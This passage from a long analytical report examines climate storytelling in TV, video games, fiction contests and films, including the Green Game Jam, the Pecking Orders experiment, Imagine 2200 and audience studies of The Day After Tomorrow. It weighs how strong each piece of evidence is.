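### Production companies and American studios

In May 2026, Banijay UK, Fremantle and ITV Studios became the first production companies to sign the pledge. British Cinematographer's *Banijay UK, Fremantle and ITV Studios sign BAFTA Albert’s Climate Content Pledge* (2026) presents this as an expansion of the pledge from broadcasters and commissioners to the people who supply them. Including suppliers makes sense because commissioners can only accept ideas that somebody pitches. Fremantle describes the commitment as developing, pitching and producing climate content. A funder could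 ask the three companies how many climate ideas they pitch each year and how many of them are bought by broadcasters, which would show whether too few are pitched or too few are approved.

Universal's GreenerLight programme, which began in 2023, covers both emissions and content. Comcast, the studio's parent company, promised that every film's "greenlight package", the documents executives use to decide whether to finance it, would include a sustainability plan. The plan covers script development, locations, sets and what characters do on screen. But NBCUniversal's *Sustainable Storytelling* commits the studio only to considering ways to include climate-friendly actions, so a film could have a plan to cut its production emissions without including any such actions in its story.

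The Sustainable Entertainment Alliance, a consortium of large studios and streaming companies, works mainly on emissions from production.

### Playing for the Planet and its yearly jam

The main climate organisation in video games is the Playing for the Planet Alliance, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded in 2019. Early members included Microsoft, Sony Interactive Entertainment, Ubisoft and Supercell, according to UNEP. By the end of 2025 the alliance had 56 members, including 15 trade bodies, regional groups and nonprofits, according to its *Annual Impact Report 2025*.

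Members make promises about both their emissions and their content. They measure their emissions and set targets to reduce them. For example, a Ubisoft studio cut the pause menu in *Star Wars Outlaws* to one frame per second, which greatly reduces the power it draws without players noticing. On content, Sony had promised an application about climate science, and it released *Climate Station* free for the PlayStation 5 in June 2025. Sony's promise was specific enough for anyone to check, unlike the broadcasters' pledge.

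Most of the Alliance's content work happens through the Green Game Jam, in which studios add environmental material to games that already have players. Game jams are usually short events where people build new games. The Alliance sets a theme each year. Most participants are studios outside the Alliance, and only ten members took part in 2025.

The additions, which the Alliance calls green activations, vary widely. In Supercell's *Boom Beach*, players were sent to rescue turtles from a villainous scientist. Players of Ubisoft's *Riders Republic* planted virtual trees for two weeks and then held an online climate march. *Love & Pies*, a puzzle game about a single mother restoring her family's café, ran a 21-day event on food, household waste and habitats. Players unlocked activists' stories and built a community garden together.

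### What a game designer can do that a screenwriter cannot

A screenwriter conveys a message through what characters say and what happens to them, while a game designer can put it into the rules. In *Eco*, players have to stop a meteor without ruining the ecosystem they live from, and if they hunt too many deer, the deer become extinct. No character has to explain overuse of resources, because players see it result from their own actions. The goals also matter, because an environmental message on a loading screen will probably have little effect if the game gives points for clearing forest.

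Timing is another difference. Studios update many mobile and online games for years after release and regularly add short events. Playing for the Planet's *6th Annual 2025 Green Game Jam Kicks Off Today* (2025) describes five months of work by the participating studios, but a studio can prepare a simple event within weeks if the game is built for such events. The makers of *Shrinking*, by contrast, may have had no time to add the Eaton fire.

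Finally, the game's software records what players do. A studio knows who started an event, how far they got and when they stopped, while a broadcaster usually knows only that a television was on. But these records cover only behaviour inside the game, and players who plant virtual trees may not change what they do at home.

The International Game Developers Association's climate group wrote a guide for designers, *Environmental Game Design Playbook* (Whittle, York, Escuadra et al., 2022), which identifies four predictors of environmentally friendly behaviour and 19 design tactics. Designers first decide what they want to change in the player, then choose a tactic from examples with evidence of their effects (One Billion Resilient, *What's in the playbook?*). Good Energy's playbook starts from a character instead. The games guide suits a medium in which designers routinely test whether players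 do what they intended, but a game designed around a lesson may feel didactic. In 2024 the group added *GreenGameDesign.com*, a website of case studies to which anyone can suggest entries.

### Players reached, money raised and trees planted

The Alliance publishes large totals for the jam. The 2021 figures come from UNEP (2022), the 2023 figures from *Game On* (Rodger, Whittle and York), and the 2025 figures from the Alliance's annual report. The values in the last column are calculated by division.

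| Year | Participants | Estimated players | Money raised | Raised per 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 studios | 130 million | $800,000 | $6.15 |
| 2023 | 40 games | 85 million a day | over $700,000 | over $8.20 |
| 2025 | 47 games | 235 million a day | $284,486 | $1.21 |

The number of players is the least informative total. For 2023 and 2025, it is the combined daily audience of the participating games, which can include people who never opened the green event. Someone who plays two of the games may be counted twice. One very popular game, such as Tencent's *Honor of Kings*, can also change the total more than dozens of small games.

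The 2025 campaign asked players to visit a web page and write a statement of support for nature, but only 71,000 did, about three in every 10,000 of the daily audience. Nearly 12,000 of these statements came from a campaign in two card games by one studio, GameDuell, so the campaign's design or audience evidently affected the response.

The money raised is a concrete result, but it doesn't show that players were persuaded. Some came from players' purchases and some from studios, including €12,500 from GameDuell. The Alliance says fundraising was not the main aim in 2025, which may partly explain the fall since 2021. The trees planted are also a concrete result, but the totals don't show how many survived, and the published figures differ widely. The Alliance credited the jam with 1.5 million trees in May 2025, while Playing for the Planet claimed "hundreds of millions" in a review of its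 first five years.

Game companies may find revenue and participation figures more persuasive. The 2025 events in the mystery game *June's Journey* earned 25% more than its makers had forecast and raised participation in live events by 11%. A forecast is a weaker comparison than a control group, and the Alliance naturally chose successful cases to publicise. Still, a studio that makes money from a green event has a reason to run another, whereas a broadcaster gets no obvious income from a line about the climate.

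### Whether climate games change behaviour

The Alliance and its partners have often relied on players' self-reports. In a survey by the environmental games company PlanetPlay, reported by PocketGamer.biz, 79% of players said they had adopted greener habits after playing green-themed games. More than 181,000 people took part, but a large sample does not make self-reports reliable.

Rodger, Whittle and York did better with *Love & Pies* by linking surveys from before and after its 2024 event to records of play. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Effect of a Commercial Video Game on Pro-Environmental Behaviour*, covers 33,910 players. Those who completed more of the event reported small gains in how much they felt they knew and, to a lesser extent, in how capable they felt of acting. The researchers found no consistent link with what players said they did in real life. The study had no control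 group, and people already becoming interested in the subject may have played more of the event, so the event may not have caused even the small gains.

The Alliance, which paid for this research, described the results more favourably than the preprint does. Playing for the Planet (2025) told studios that players who completed an average of 20 milestones had shown "meaningful shifts in the climate behaviours" that the game promoted. The preprint does not support that claim. Its caution is more credible because Whittle and York had also written the design guide and so had reason to hope for a better result.

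The strongest evidence that a climate game can change behaviour comes from a randomised experiment. *Fun and change* (Fang, Innocenti and Vogt, 2026) assigned 4,034 British adults to play one of four versions of a story game, *Pecking Orders*. Sony paid for the research, and its studio Media Molecule helped make the game, according to Oxford Smith School's *Computer game developed in partnership with Smith School and Oxford Saïd researchers* (2025).

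The researchers had preregistered their design as *Can combining education and entertainment in video games promote pro-environmental behaviour?* (2025). All four versions of the game had the same main story and asked the player to choose food. In the control version, the choices had no consequences. In one treatment version, the landscape flourished or deteriorated depending on what the player ate. In a second, other characters commented on the choices, and a fashionable club admitted or rejected the player at the end. The third combined both kinds of feedback. Only 15% to 20% of the text in the treatment versions was educational.

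After about 40 minutes of play, participants shopped in an imitation online supermarket with some 300 Tesco products and a virtual budget of £50. The researchers scored each product's environmental impact from 0 to 100. Players of the treatment versions chose baskets with 20% less impact than the control group's. When they shopped again two or three weeks later, the difference was 8–10%. The effect lasted especially well among people whose habits had been the least sustainable.

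This is much better evidence than a count of players, but the study's setting made an effect easier to find. The researchers recruited the participants and surveyed them three times. The first shopping trip came immediately after a game about food, so many participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. To make the choices matter, the researchers planned to give ten randomly chosen people their basket, but with 4,034 participants, the expected value was about 12 pence each. The later result is harder to dismiss, though it came from the same imitation shop. A record of what people bought with their own money would be stronger evidence.

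Smaller experiments give less reason for optimism:

- In *Environmental edutainment games and pro-environmental behavior of primary school students*, playing an environmental game did not significantly change how much money children gave to environmental groups, although it seemed to make some of them more likely to give.
- *Digital technologies for behavioral change in sustainability domains*, a review, describes a test of *Eco* in which people who watched the trailer behaved more sustainably afterwards, for example by using reusable water bottles. Those who played the game did not.
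- In the British part of *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, 72% of people who played a story game about the future climate imagined their future selves, compared with 49% of those who played a placebo game. They felt more empathy, but also more sadness, anxiety and helplessness.

The *Eco* result counts against the idea that rules persuade better than pictures. Players may have been concentrating on the meteor, or the trailer may have stated the message more plainly. Helplessness is a worse sign, because it is the opposite of efficacy. Like the successful health dramas, *Pecking Orders* asked for something people could do right away, in this case something any shopper could do that week. It also increased players' sense of efficacy.

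### Weaker targets and the position in 2026

The games industry has kept up its game jam more successfully than its emissions targets. In 2021, 60% of Alliance members had pledged to be net zero or carbon negative by 2030, according to UNEP. In 2025, only 46.1% had a net zero target with any deadline for their games business, and several had postponed the date. Because the membership has changed, the drop does not mean that one in seven companies broke a pledge. Most of the decline came from studios with fewer than 100 staff, while the larger companies kept their goals.

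According to the annual report, 16.7% of members, which would be about five companies, had a public, validated plan for reaching net zero, and another 26.7% were working on one. Many members do not yet count the electricity that players use, although it is often a game company's largest source of emissions. Until now the Alliance has asked members whether they are on track, but it planned to begin independent assessments in 2026.

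Membership is growing slowly. The Alliance reported a 12% rise in 2025 and ended the year with 56 members, which implies that it started with 50. Since 12 joined, about six must have left. GamesBeat's *UN’s Playing for the Planet reached 108M gamers* gave a total of 58 earlier that year, so the Alliance may have lost more than six members or changed how it counts them.

The Alliance blames a difficult economy and a changing political climate for some of its problems, but 95% of members said they were satisfied. For the 2026 jam, it chose reefs and rainforests as the theme and fundraising as the goal. It also wanted studios to teach players more about the subject, which is harder to measure than donations.

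## Climate fiction contests and what readers took from the stories

Written fiction is the cheapest kind of climate story to commission. An organiser can get a dozen publishable short stories for less than $10,000 in prize money, without persuading a studio or a broadcaster. Short stories are also easy to test, because researchers can give different stories to different groups of people.

### Three contests and a prize

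People write something new for a contest, whereas a prize usually goes to a book that is already published. The table compares three contests with the Climate Fiction Prize. The prize money for Imagine 2200 comes from Locus's *2024/2025 Imagine 2200 Contest Open* (2024) and the number of entries from Grist's *Imagine 2200*. The other figures come from Arizona State University's *Climate fiction contest*, Green Stories, and Climate Spring's *Climate Fiction Prize announces 2026 longlist* (2026).

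| Scheme | What can win | Prize money | Entries | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Change, Arizona State University | Short stories | $1,000, and $100 for each of nine finalists | over 580 (2020) | In September 2026 its page still gave 2020 as the latest round |
| Imagine 2200, Grist | Unpublished stories of 2,500 to 5,000 words | $3,000, $2,000, $1,000, and $300 for each of nine finalists | 1,000 (2024 collection) | Grist was still publishing stories in December 2025 |
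| Green Stories, University of Southampton | Unpublished work in several formats | Varies; £700 for a video contest in 2022 | – | Active in 2026 |
| Climate Fiction Prize, Climate Spring | Published novels | £10,000 | 12 longlisted (2026) | 2027 prize under way |

Everything Change is the oldest of the four. Its first round, in 2016, drew more than 700 entries from 67 countries, according to ASU News' *Anthology "Everything Change" imagines future of Earth* (2016). The science fiction novelist Kim Stanley Robinson helped judge it, and the university gave the resulting anthologies away online.

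The environmental magazine Grist started the climate fiction contest Imagine 2200 in 2021. Entry is free, and each adult may submit one story in English. For the 2024 round, Grist also arranged a writing residency of up to four weeks in a cabin, with a $3,000 honorarium.

Green Stories began in 2018 under Denise Baden, a professor at the University of Southampton, and has held 20 free competitions, according to the university. It helps entrants more than most contests do. Before a competition about green cleaning, for example, they could bring drafts to an online workshop and get comments from experienced writers, judges and an expert on bacteria.

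These contests attract experienced writers as well as beginners. ASU News' *In the face of climate chaos, writers find grief and hope* (2019) notes that Barbara Litkowski, the 2018 winner of Everything Change, had a master's degree in creative writing and had already published fiction. Locus' *Imagine 2200 Short Story Winners* (2021) lists Rich Larson in third place in Grist's first contest, and Locus' *2025 Imagine 2200 Contest Winners* (2025) lists him as a finalist.

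Grist's prizes total $8,700 for 12 stories, an average of $725, and Arizona State's total $1,900 for ten, an average of $190. Organizers also need people to read the entries, which would take about 230 hours for a single reading of 1,000 entries if they average 3,500 words.

Climate Spring, which supports climate storytelling, awarded the first Climate Fiction Prize in May 2025 to Abi Daré for *And So I Roar*. Helen Phillips won in 2026 for *Hum*, which is about a family in a near future of climate change and dizzying technological advances (Climate Spring, *Hum by Helen Phillips wins 2026 Climate Fiction Prize*, 2026). Publishers submit the novels, and the 2026 judges included the climatologist Friederike Otto and a YouTube book reviewer (Climate Spring, *Climate Fiction Prize opens second year submissions with stellar judging panel*).

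A chance of winning £10,000 is a weak reason to spend years on a novel, so the prize probably leads to few new books. It mainly draws attention to existing ones, which helps some books more than others. The first longlist included Samantha Harvey's *Orbital*, which had already won the Booker Prize and had little need for more attention.

The Globe Theatre's new prize for climate plays combines the two models. EBNet's *The Last Plastic Fork* reports that the winner will receive £15,000 and support to develop the play.

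### Hopeful futures or an open brief

Grist and Green Stories tell writers what kind of future to imagine. In its 2024 call for Imagine 2200, Grist asked for stories set in a world where humanity has overcome the climate crisis and become more just. Green Stories asks in *Competitions* for stories that show what a sustainable society might look like.

Arizona State began with a more open brief, inviting stories in 2018 in any genre about what climate change does to "actual people in specific places", according to ASU News' *ASU Imagination and Climate Futures Initiative announces winners of short story contest* (2018). By 2020 it was asking for futures shaped by climate action. The Climate Fiction Prize leaves the tone to the novelists, and BusinessGreen's *Dystopian novel about the 'Disneyfication of nature' wins £10,000 Climate Fiction Prize* describes the 2026 winner as dystopian.

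The argument for asking for hopeful stories is that writers already write plenty of disaster stories, so a contest should pay for what is missing. A story in which a solution works can also give readers something to copy. But a story set after the problem is solved can skip how people overcame opposition and paid for the changes, which is the hard part. Asking for hope also excludes writers whose best idea is a tragedy.

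### Who reads climate novels

Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, who later helped devise the Climate Reality Check, wanted to know whether climate novels reach people who are not already worried. In *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018), he surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works, mostly novels. He recruited them in September 2016 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To check that they had read the book, he asked them to describe the plot and searched online for signs that they had copied their answers. He also asked 205 other users of the site the same background questions.

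| Share of respondents | Climate fiction readers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Concerned about climate change a great deal or a fair amount | 72.3% | 57.4% |

The gap in concern is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25. The novels may have caused some of it, but readers were also younger and more liberal, and the novels cannot explain the age difference and probably explain little of the political one. Most of these books also have their subject printed on the back cover, and Schneider-Mayerson concluded that they are unlikely to get a message to sceptics without the sceptics noticing.

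His respondents had usually found the book through other people. A recommendation had led 44.1% to it and a good review 26.7%, while only 2.5% had read it for a class. That is encouraging for a prize, which generates reviews and conversation. But Schneider-Mayerson argues in a later essay, *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, that stories meant for people who don't think about climate change should not be marketed as climate stories. The Climate Fiction Prize, by its name, markets its winners as climate stories, so it may mostly sell books to readers who already agree with them.

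### What the readers felt and did

When Schneider-Mayerson asked readers how the book had made them feel, only 26% of the answers were at all positive. Readers described themselves as helpless, guilty, scared or depressed. A man who had read the diplomatic thriller *Ultimatum* reasoned that if the disaster is inevitable, "maybe we're the type of species that deserves it". Schneider-Mayerson worried that such feelings discourage people from taking action. However, the survey did not compare these books with other novels, and readers of a murder mystery might also report being scared.

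Almost half of respondents (48.4%) had discussed the book with friends or family, which may be the most useful result because most Americans rarely talk about climate change. Their later responses were less impressive. After reading Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, a teacher in Texas reconsidered her priorities and started using recyclable shopping bags. A chemist in Illinois thought about how to prepare for her own survival.

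In January 2018 Schneider-Mayerson asked 86 readers of Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a thriller about drought in the American Southwest, to rank actions against climate change by effectiveness. They ranked recycling well ahead of everything else and voting fourth. A control group of 183 people gave similar rankings, so there is no sign that readers had learned from the novel which actions work.

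*The Water Knife* attracted more moderates and conservatives than other climate novels, and it seemed to increase sympathy for migrants. But it also left some readers afraid of desperate people who might want their water, an effect its author did not intend. One of these readers was a cashier in Pennsylvania who called himself very liberal.

All these answers come from people who chose a climate novel, remembered it and agreed to write about it. They leave out anyone who gave up after ten pages or would never have picked up the book. The answers can show how a novel can affect a willing reader, but those effects shouldn't be generalized to the whole population. Open surveys have the same problem to a greater degree. The website Dragonfly.eco received 103 responses to a survey about environmental fiction, and the survey's author, who called it casual, filled it in herself.

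### An effect that faded within a month

Random assignment solves part of this problem. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on climate fiction. One group read Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a drought-stricken future. Another read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story about people who deny or avoid the seriousness of climate change. The control group read a story by David Foster Wallace.

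Readers of either climate story worried more about climate change than the control group did, gave it a higher priority, and expected it to do more harm to themselves and to future generations. Schneider-Mayerson calls the effects small to medium, which by convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Absorption in the story explained part of the change, and identification with the characters also did for some outcomes.

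When the researchers questioned the participants again a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. Smaller effects could have remained undetected. If the 1,671 participants were split equally among the three groups, a difference would have to reach about 0.12 standard deviations to be significant, and more if some people did not return. Even so, the effects seem to have faded faster than what viewers learned from *Grey's Anatomy*, perhaps because a single fact is easier to retain than a slightly higher level of worry.

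Schneider-Mayerson considers the result a lower limit, because a novel takes many hours to read and people come across climate stories repeatedly. That is plausible, but the experiment had advantages that ordinary life lacks. It included only people in Yale's Concerned and Cautious groups, leaving out the most alarmed and the doubtful. Grist's *With the world on fire* adds that the participants were interested in fiction. The result therefore applies to receptive readers, and outside the experiment a magazine or publisher would first have to get them to open the story.

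Critics and supporters both sometimes overstate their case. Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* describes the participants as a small group, though 1,671 is large for an experiment of this kind. The experiment also appears as a chapter in a 2023 book, which readers could mistake for a second study with the same result.

### George's vegan lunch

Two British experiments tested a story closer to what Grist and Green Stories ask for, in which an ordinary person does something about the problem. In the story, George has a vegan lunch with friends and signs a climate petition at work. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* (Sabherwal and Shreedhar, 2022) compares three versions in which he does these things for different reasons: to protect the environment, to win his friends' approval or to improve his health. The researchers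 randomly assigned 903 British adults to one of these or to a control story. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and participants did not have to be worried about the climate.

Only the version in which George wanted to protect the environment made a difference. Compared with the control story, it increased support for climate policies by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.46), from 4.22 to 4.53 on a seven-point scale. It also increased intentions to act with others by 0.24 standard deviations and intentions to change one's own habits by 0.20.

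When George ate the vegan meal for his health, readers were no more inclined to support climate policy than the control group. This result is relevant to Good Energy's advice about placements because it suggests that showing a green habit does little to increase that support unless the script links the habit to climate change.

Participants in the experiment could also give part of their £1 payment to an environmental charity, knowing that the researchers would pay out ten times the amounts for one person in ten. The average gift was between 46 and 49 pence in every group, so the story did not change how much people gave, although it had changed what they said they would do.

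In *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024), Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado then compared the George story with plain information. In March 2022 they assigned 1,085 British adults to five groups, which either read the story, listened to it, watched an animated version, read a factual text based on a UN climate report, or read an unrelated story. The factual text produced more support for climate policies, stronger intentions to change personal habits, and more sadness and guilt than the written story did. The animated version raised donations the most.

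Other comparisons between stories and facts conflict. Shreedhar and her colleagues cite an American experiment with 158 people in which a story about a woman cutting her waste led to more recycling and donations than information did. In another experiment, with 438 people, stories about the melting Arctic, one of them involving Santa Claus, did no better than facts and seemed to weaken intentions to act. The claim that stories persuade better than information is therefore too general. But researchers wrote the George story for an experiment, and a prizewinning writer might write a more persuasive story about the same lunch.

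### Whether solutions persuade better than catastrophe

Baden's own research is the main support for the Green Stories brief. In *Green Stories Writing Competitions*, she reports that catastrophic tales are less likely to inspire greener behaviour than stories with solutions or mainstream stories with green ideas slipped in. She runs the competitions, so she has a stake in the result. Her finding is also only comparative, so the other kinds of story could do better than catastrophic ones and still have only a small effect.

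The other experiments do not settle the question. Bacigalupi's bleak future and Simpson's realistic present had similar effects in 2020, but neither story is hopeful. George takes sensible action in the present, but nobody compared his story with one about a catastrophe. At a 2025 conference of IGEL, the international society for the empirical study of literature, researchers presented new experiments on climate narratives with Indian, German and American participants, including a comparison of dystopian and utopian fiction. The work with Indian participants is especially welcome because Schneider-Mayerson's and Shreedhar's studies used only American or British readers.

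A contest organiser could inexpensively test how a story's ending affects readers. One writer would give the same story a hopeful ending and a disastrous one, and the organiser would randomly assign the two versions to readers who had not asked for climate fiction. A questionnaire after reading and another a month later would show whether either ending had a lasting effect.

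## What climate films did to their audiences

A cinema film can reach far more people than a prizewinning short story, but researchers have little control over who sees it. Its viewers chose to watch it, so they may already differ from people who didn't. Random assignment solves this problem, as it did in the test of the animated version of George's vegan lunch. But researchers commissioned that animation for a study, and its viewers didn't have to buy tickets as a cinema audience does.

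The evidence on commercial films is weaker, and much of it concerns one film, Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic ocean current and causes a sudden ice age. *Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) lists five studies of the film's audiences, from the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

### Filmgoers questioned before and after

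For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, in June 2004 who had already bought tickets for *The Day After Tomorrow*. They gave each person one questionnaire before the film and an almost identical one afterwards. Of the 404 people who started, 301 completed both. Because the study compares each viewer's answers before and after the film, differences between viewers and people who stayed at home can't explain a change. News events are also unlikely to explain a change over two hours.

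Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. The 95% interval for the rise is about 0.10 to 0.28, and the effect size is small, at about 0.2. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, though the film is about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not change significantly, so people did not simply rate everything higher the second time.

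However, viewers rated their chance of experiencing climate change in their own lifetime lower after the film (5.32 on an eight-point scale) than before it (5.55).

The German study, *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), found a larger shift in the same direction. It matched before-and-after questionnaires from 1,118 filmgoers in six cities. The share who considered a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%. Between the two questionnaires, 247 people dropped that answer and 69 adopted it. Most of the 247 chose "rather probable" instead, and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from about 9% to 11%.

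Neither study had a control group, such as people answering the same questions before and after a different disaster film. Reusswig and colleagues report that they dropped the idea for lack of time and money. Some of the rise in concern may therefore come from viewers guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. Such guessing cannot explain why viewers became less certain that climate change would happen, so this unwelcome result is more credible than the rise in concern.

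The researchers disagree about the reason. Lowe and colleagues think that viewers treated the extreme events as science fiction. One participant in their discussion groups objected that the world cannot freeze in a day. But only about 10% of the German viewers considered the film purely fictional, and around 80% thought it exaggerated a scientifically sound idea. Reusswig and colleagues suggest instead that people had expected slow warming in distant countries, and became less sure what climate change was when the film showed them sudden cold in New York. They call this explanation highly speculative. Under either explanation, a film can make a danger seem both more serious and less likely.

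Nine in ten German viewers said they had learned at least a little from the film, and their examples often included the role of ocean currents. But some of what viewers learned was wrong. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog post, describes a British study by Andrew Balmford and colleagues, who questioned some filmgoers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more on reducing greenhouse gases but understood the science less accurately. The blogger warns that people are generous when the spending is hypothetical, as it was in this study.

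### After the credits

Questionnaires filled in at the cinema record viewers' reactions right after the film. Lowe and colleagues invited their Norwich respondents to discussion groups a month later, and 11 came. One participant said that "the feelings fade don't they" as daily life goes on. Another had spent about a month after the horror film *28 Days Later* wondering how to survive in a country of zombies, and said that *The Day After Tomorrow* had done only what every film does. Some reported recycling more. Eleven volunteers are too few to estimate how common these reactions were, but their accounts are a reason not to assume that the questionnaire results lasted. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned 149 German viewers about four weeks after the film to check whether its effects had persisted. They could match only 101 of them to the earlier questionnaires, and they warn that people who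 volunteered for the extra interview were an especially self-selected group.

Howell's own study, of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), followed viewers for longer. In this British film, Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who watches documentary footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves. The makers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. Howell attended 21 screenings in Edinburgh, where 241 people completed questionnaires before and after the film. Ten to 14 weeks later, 162 of them completed another.

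Immediately after the film, viewers felt more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something about climate change. They were also less inclined to say they were already doing as much as they could. The gains in motivation and confidence had disappeared by the third questionnaire. With 162 people, Howell could have missed a small lasting effect but would have seen a large one.

Some viewers reported new actions, such as changes in travel or energy use, but these are difficult to attribute to the film because the audience was unusually committed. Before the screening, 81.7% were "very concerned" about climate change, 61.8% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it, and 36.1% were active in one. Many would probably have taken some new action in those ten weeks anyway, and Howell had no comparison group of similar people who had not seen the film. In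 a later analysis, Howell (2014) found that intentions did not necessarily lead to action and questioned whether participants could reliably say what had caused their behaviour.

### Viewers compared with people who stayed at home

The best-known study of *The Day After Tomorrow* is American. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) describes two nationally representative surveys, one a week before the film's release and the other four weeks later. The later survey included extra people who had seen the film so Leiserowitz could compare viewers with non-viewers.

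In a later essay named after the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers expected more intense storms and other extreme weather within 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers also supported climate policies more, were more willing to say they would change their habits, and differed from non-viewers in how they intended to vote in that year's presidential election. Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale".

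A gap like this can arise from who chooses to see a climate film, even if the film has no effect. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults where the film changes nobody's mind. Half of the adults are interested in the environment. Of that half, 90% are concerned about global warming and 20% see the film. Of the other half, 60% are concerned and 5% see it.

| | Saw the film | Concerned | Did not see it | Concerned |
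|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in the environment | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
| Not interested | 25 | 15 | 475 | 285 |
| Everyone | 125 | 105 (84%) | 875 | 645 (74%) |

Within each of the upper rows, viewers and non-viewers are equally concerned. The gap in the bottom row is ten percentage points, nearly as large as the real one, so someone who looked only at that row would conclude that the film was persuasive.

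Statistical controls try to compare people who are otherwise similar. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political factors, and the differences between viewers and non-viewers remained. But two people of the same age, income and party can still differ in how much they care about the environment, and the one who cares more is more likely to buy a ticket.

Self-selection is a bigger problem for some films than for others. Only 5% of the Norwich audience said they came because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. In Germany 35.9% gave interest in the climate as one reason, though a climate research institute was asking. At *The Age of Stupid* 77.6% had come partly out of interest or concern. Self-selection is therefore probably a moderate problem for a summer blockbuster, but it would make comparing viewers with non-viewers almost worthless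 for a campaigning documentary.

One of the American results is hard to attribute to self-selection. Viewers of the film were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. People interested in the environment have no obvious reason to expect an ice age, so viewers probably got the idea from the film. Reusswig and colleagues, however, rate the idea of a new ice age as very improbable or simply false.

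The American and German results also appear to conflict. Leiserowitz reports that American viewers became more convinced that climate change was real, whereas the German study found that viewers became less certain of it. The Germans' certainty may have had more room to fall, since 91% thought climate change at least rather probable before the film. The Americans also answered up to three weeks after seeing it, when the confusion may have passed. But the results may not conflict if self-selection exaggerated the film's apparent effect on the American viewers.

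The film had at most a modest effect on American opinion as a whole. About 10% of Americans saw it in the cinema, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it raised concern across the population by only 1.1 points, which an ordinary opinion poll would not detect. That would still be a lot of people for one film to influence. Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* quotes Leiserowitz as saying that the film influenced American opinion more than Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* "in terms of just pure numbers".

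His essay mentions a third survey, which he designed to look for long-term effects four months after the release, but does not report its results. The essay's claim about impact therefore rests on the first few weeks.

### Asking viewers whether a series changed them

The Norman Lear Center studied *Extrapolations* (2023), an Apple TV+ drama about people making hard choices in a climate-ravaged future. In addition to its finding about knowledge and attitudes, the center reported that the series inspired some viewers to take action, based on viewers' own accounts of how it affected them.

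Such answers can differ widely from measured changes, as Howell found with *The Age of Stupid*. When she asked viewers whether the film had increased their concern, 52.3% said "a lot" and 30.3% said "a bit". But the share who rated themselves "very concerned" rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which was not statistically significant. Part of the discrepancy comes from the scale, because people who had already chosen the highest answer could not go higher. Howell also suspected that viewers who sympathised with the film's aims were inclined to credit it with increasing their concern.

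Viewers of *Extrapolations* had the same reason to be generous about its effect on them. A person who has just spent eight evenings on a series about climate change does not want to say that it made no difference. Those who gave up after the first episode would have answered differently if asked. Viewers' own accounts can still show which scenes they remember or what confused them. To learn whether their knowledge changed, it is better to ask a factual question before and after viewing, as the *Grey's Anatomy* researchers did.

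### Whether viewers see the climate in a comet

*Don't Look Up* (2021) tests whether a film can persuade people about climate change without mentioning it. Two astronomers discover a comet heading for Earth, and politicians and television presenters refuse to take them seriously. John August doubted whether audiences would connect the comet with the climate.

The film's popularity does not refute him, because people can enjoy a satire about a comet, or about television, and come away without thinking about climate change. USC Public Exchange's *Entertainment Media and Climate Change Database Trends* (2024), a summary of research and journalism on climate entertainment, lists *Don't Look Up* among the climate titles and allegories that commentators praise for their commercial success.

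*The Day After Tomorrow* gives some reason to worry about this, even though its characters talk openly about global warming. Lowe and colleagues asked viewers to choose the main causes of the sudden change in the film, allowing more than one answer. 83% chose fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic, and only 30% chose greenhouse gases. Fresh water is the immediate cause in the story, so that answer was correct, but most viewers did not connect the change to human emissions. Viewers of an allegory would have to make that connection without hearing it from the characters.

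The film's average effect would also be smaller if some viewers missed the allegory. Suppose that 40% of viewers see climate change in the comet and their concern rises by 0.2 standard deviations, while the rest are unaffected. The average effect across the audience is then 0.08 standard deviations, and a researcher would need about six times more participants to detect this than to detect an effect of 0.2. The viewers who recognise the allegory are also likely to be those who already think about climate change, so the film would do less to raise concern among viewers who don't, though they have more need of it.

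The right experiment would randomly assign people to watch *Don't Look Up* or another satire, then ask them what the film was about before any question mentions the climate. Half of the *Don't Look Up* group could first read a sentence explaining that the comet stands for climate change. If only this half became more concerned about the climate, the film would need the explanation to persuade people, and campaigners would have to spread it through interviews and advertising.

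An allegory can also mislead viewers who understand it. Unlike climate change, the comet arrives on a known date, has no human cause, and could be removed by one successful mission. A viewer could come away convinced that scientists deserve a hearing but with no better idea of what to do about fossil fuels.

### Fear and hope

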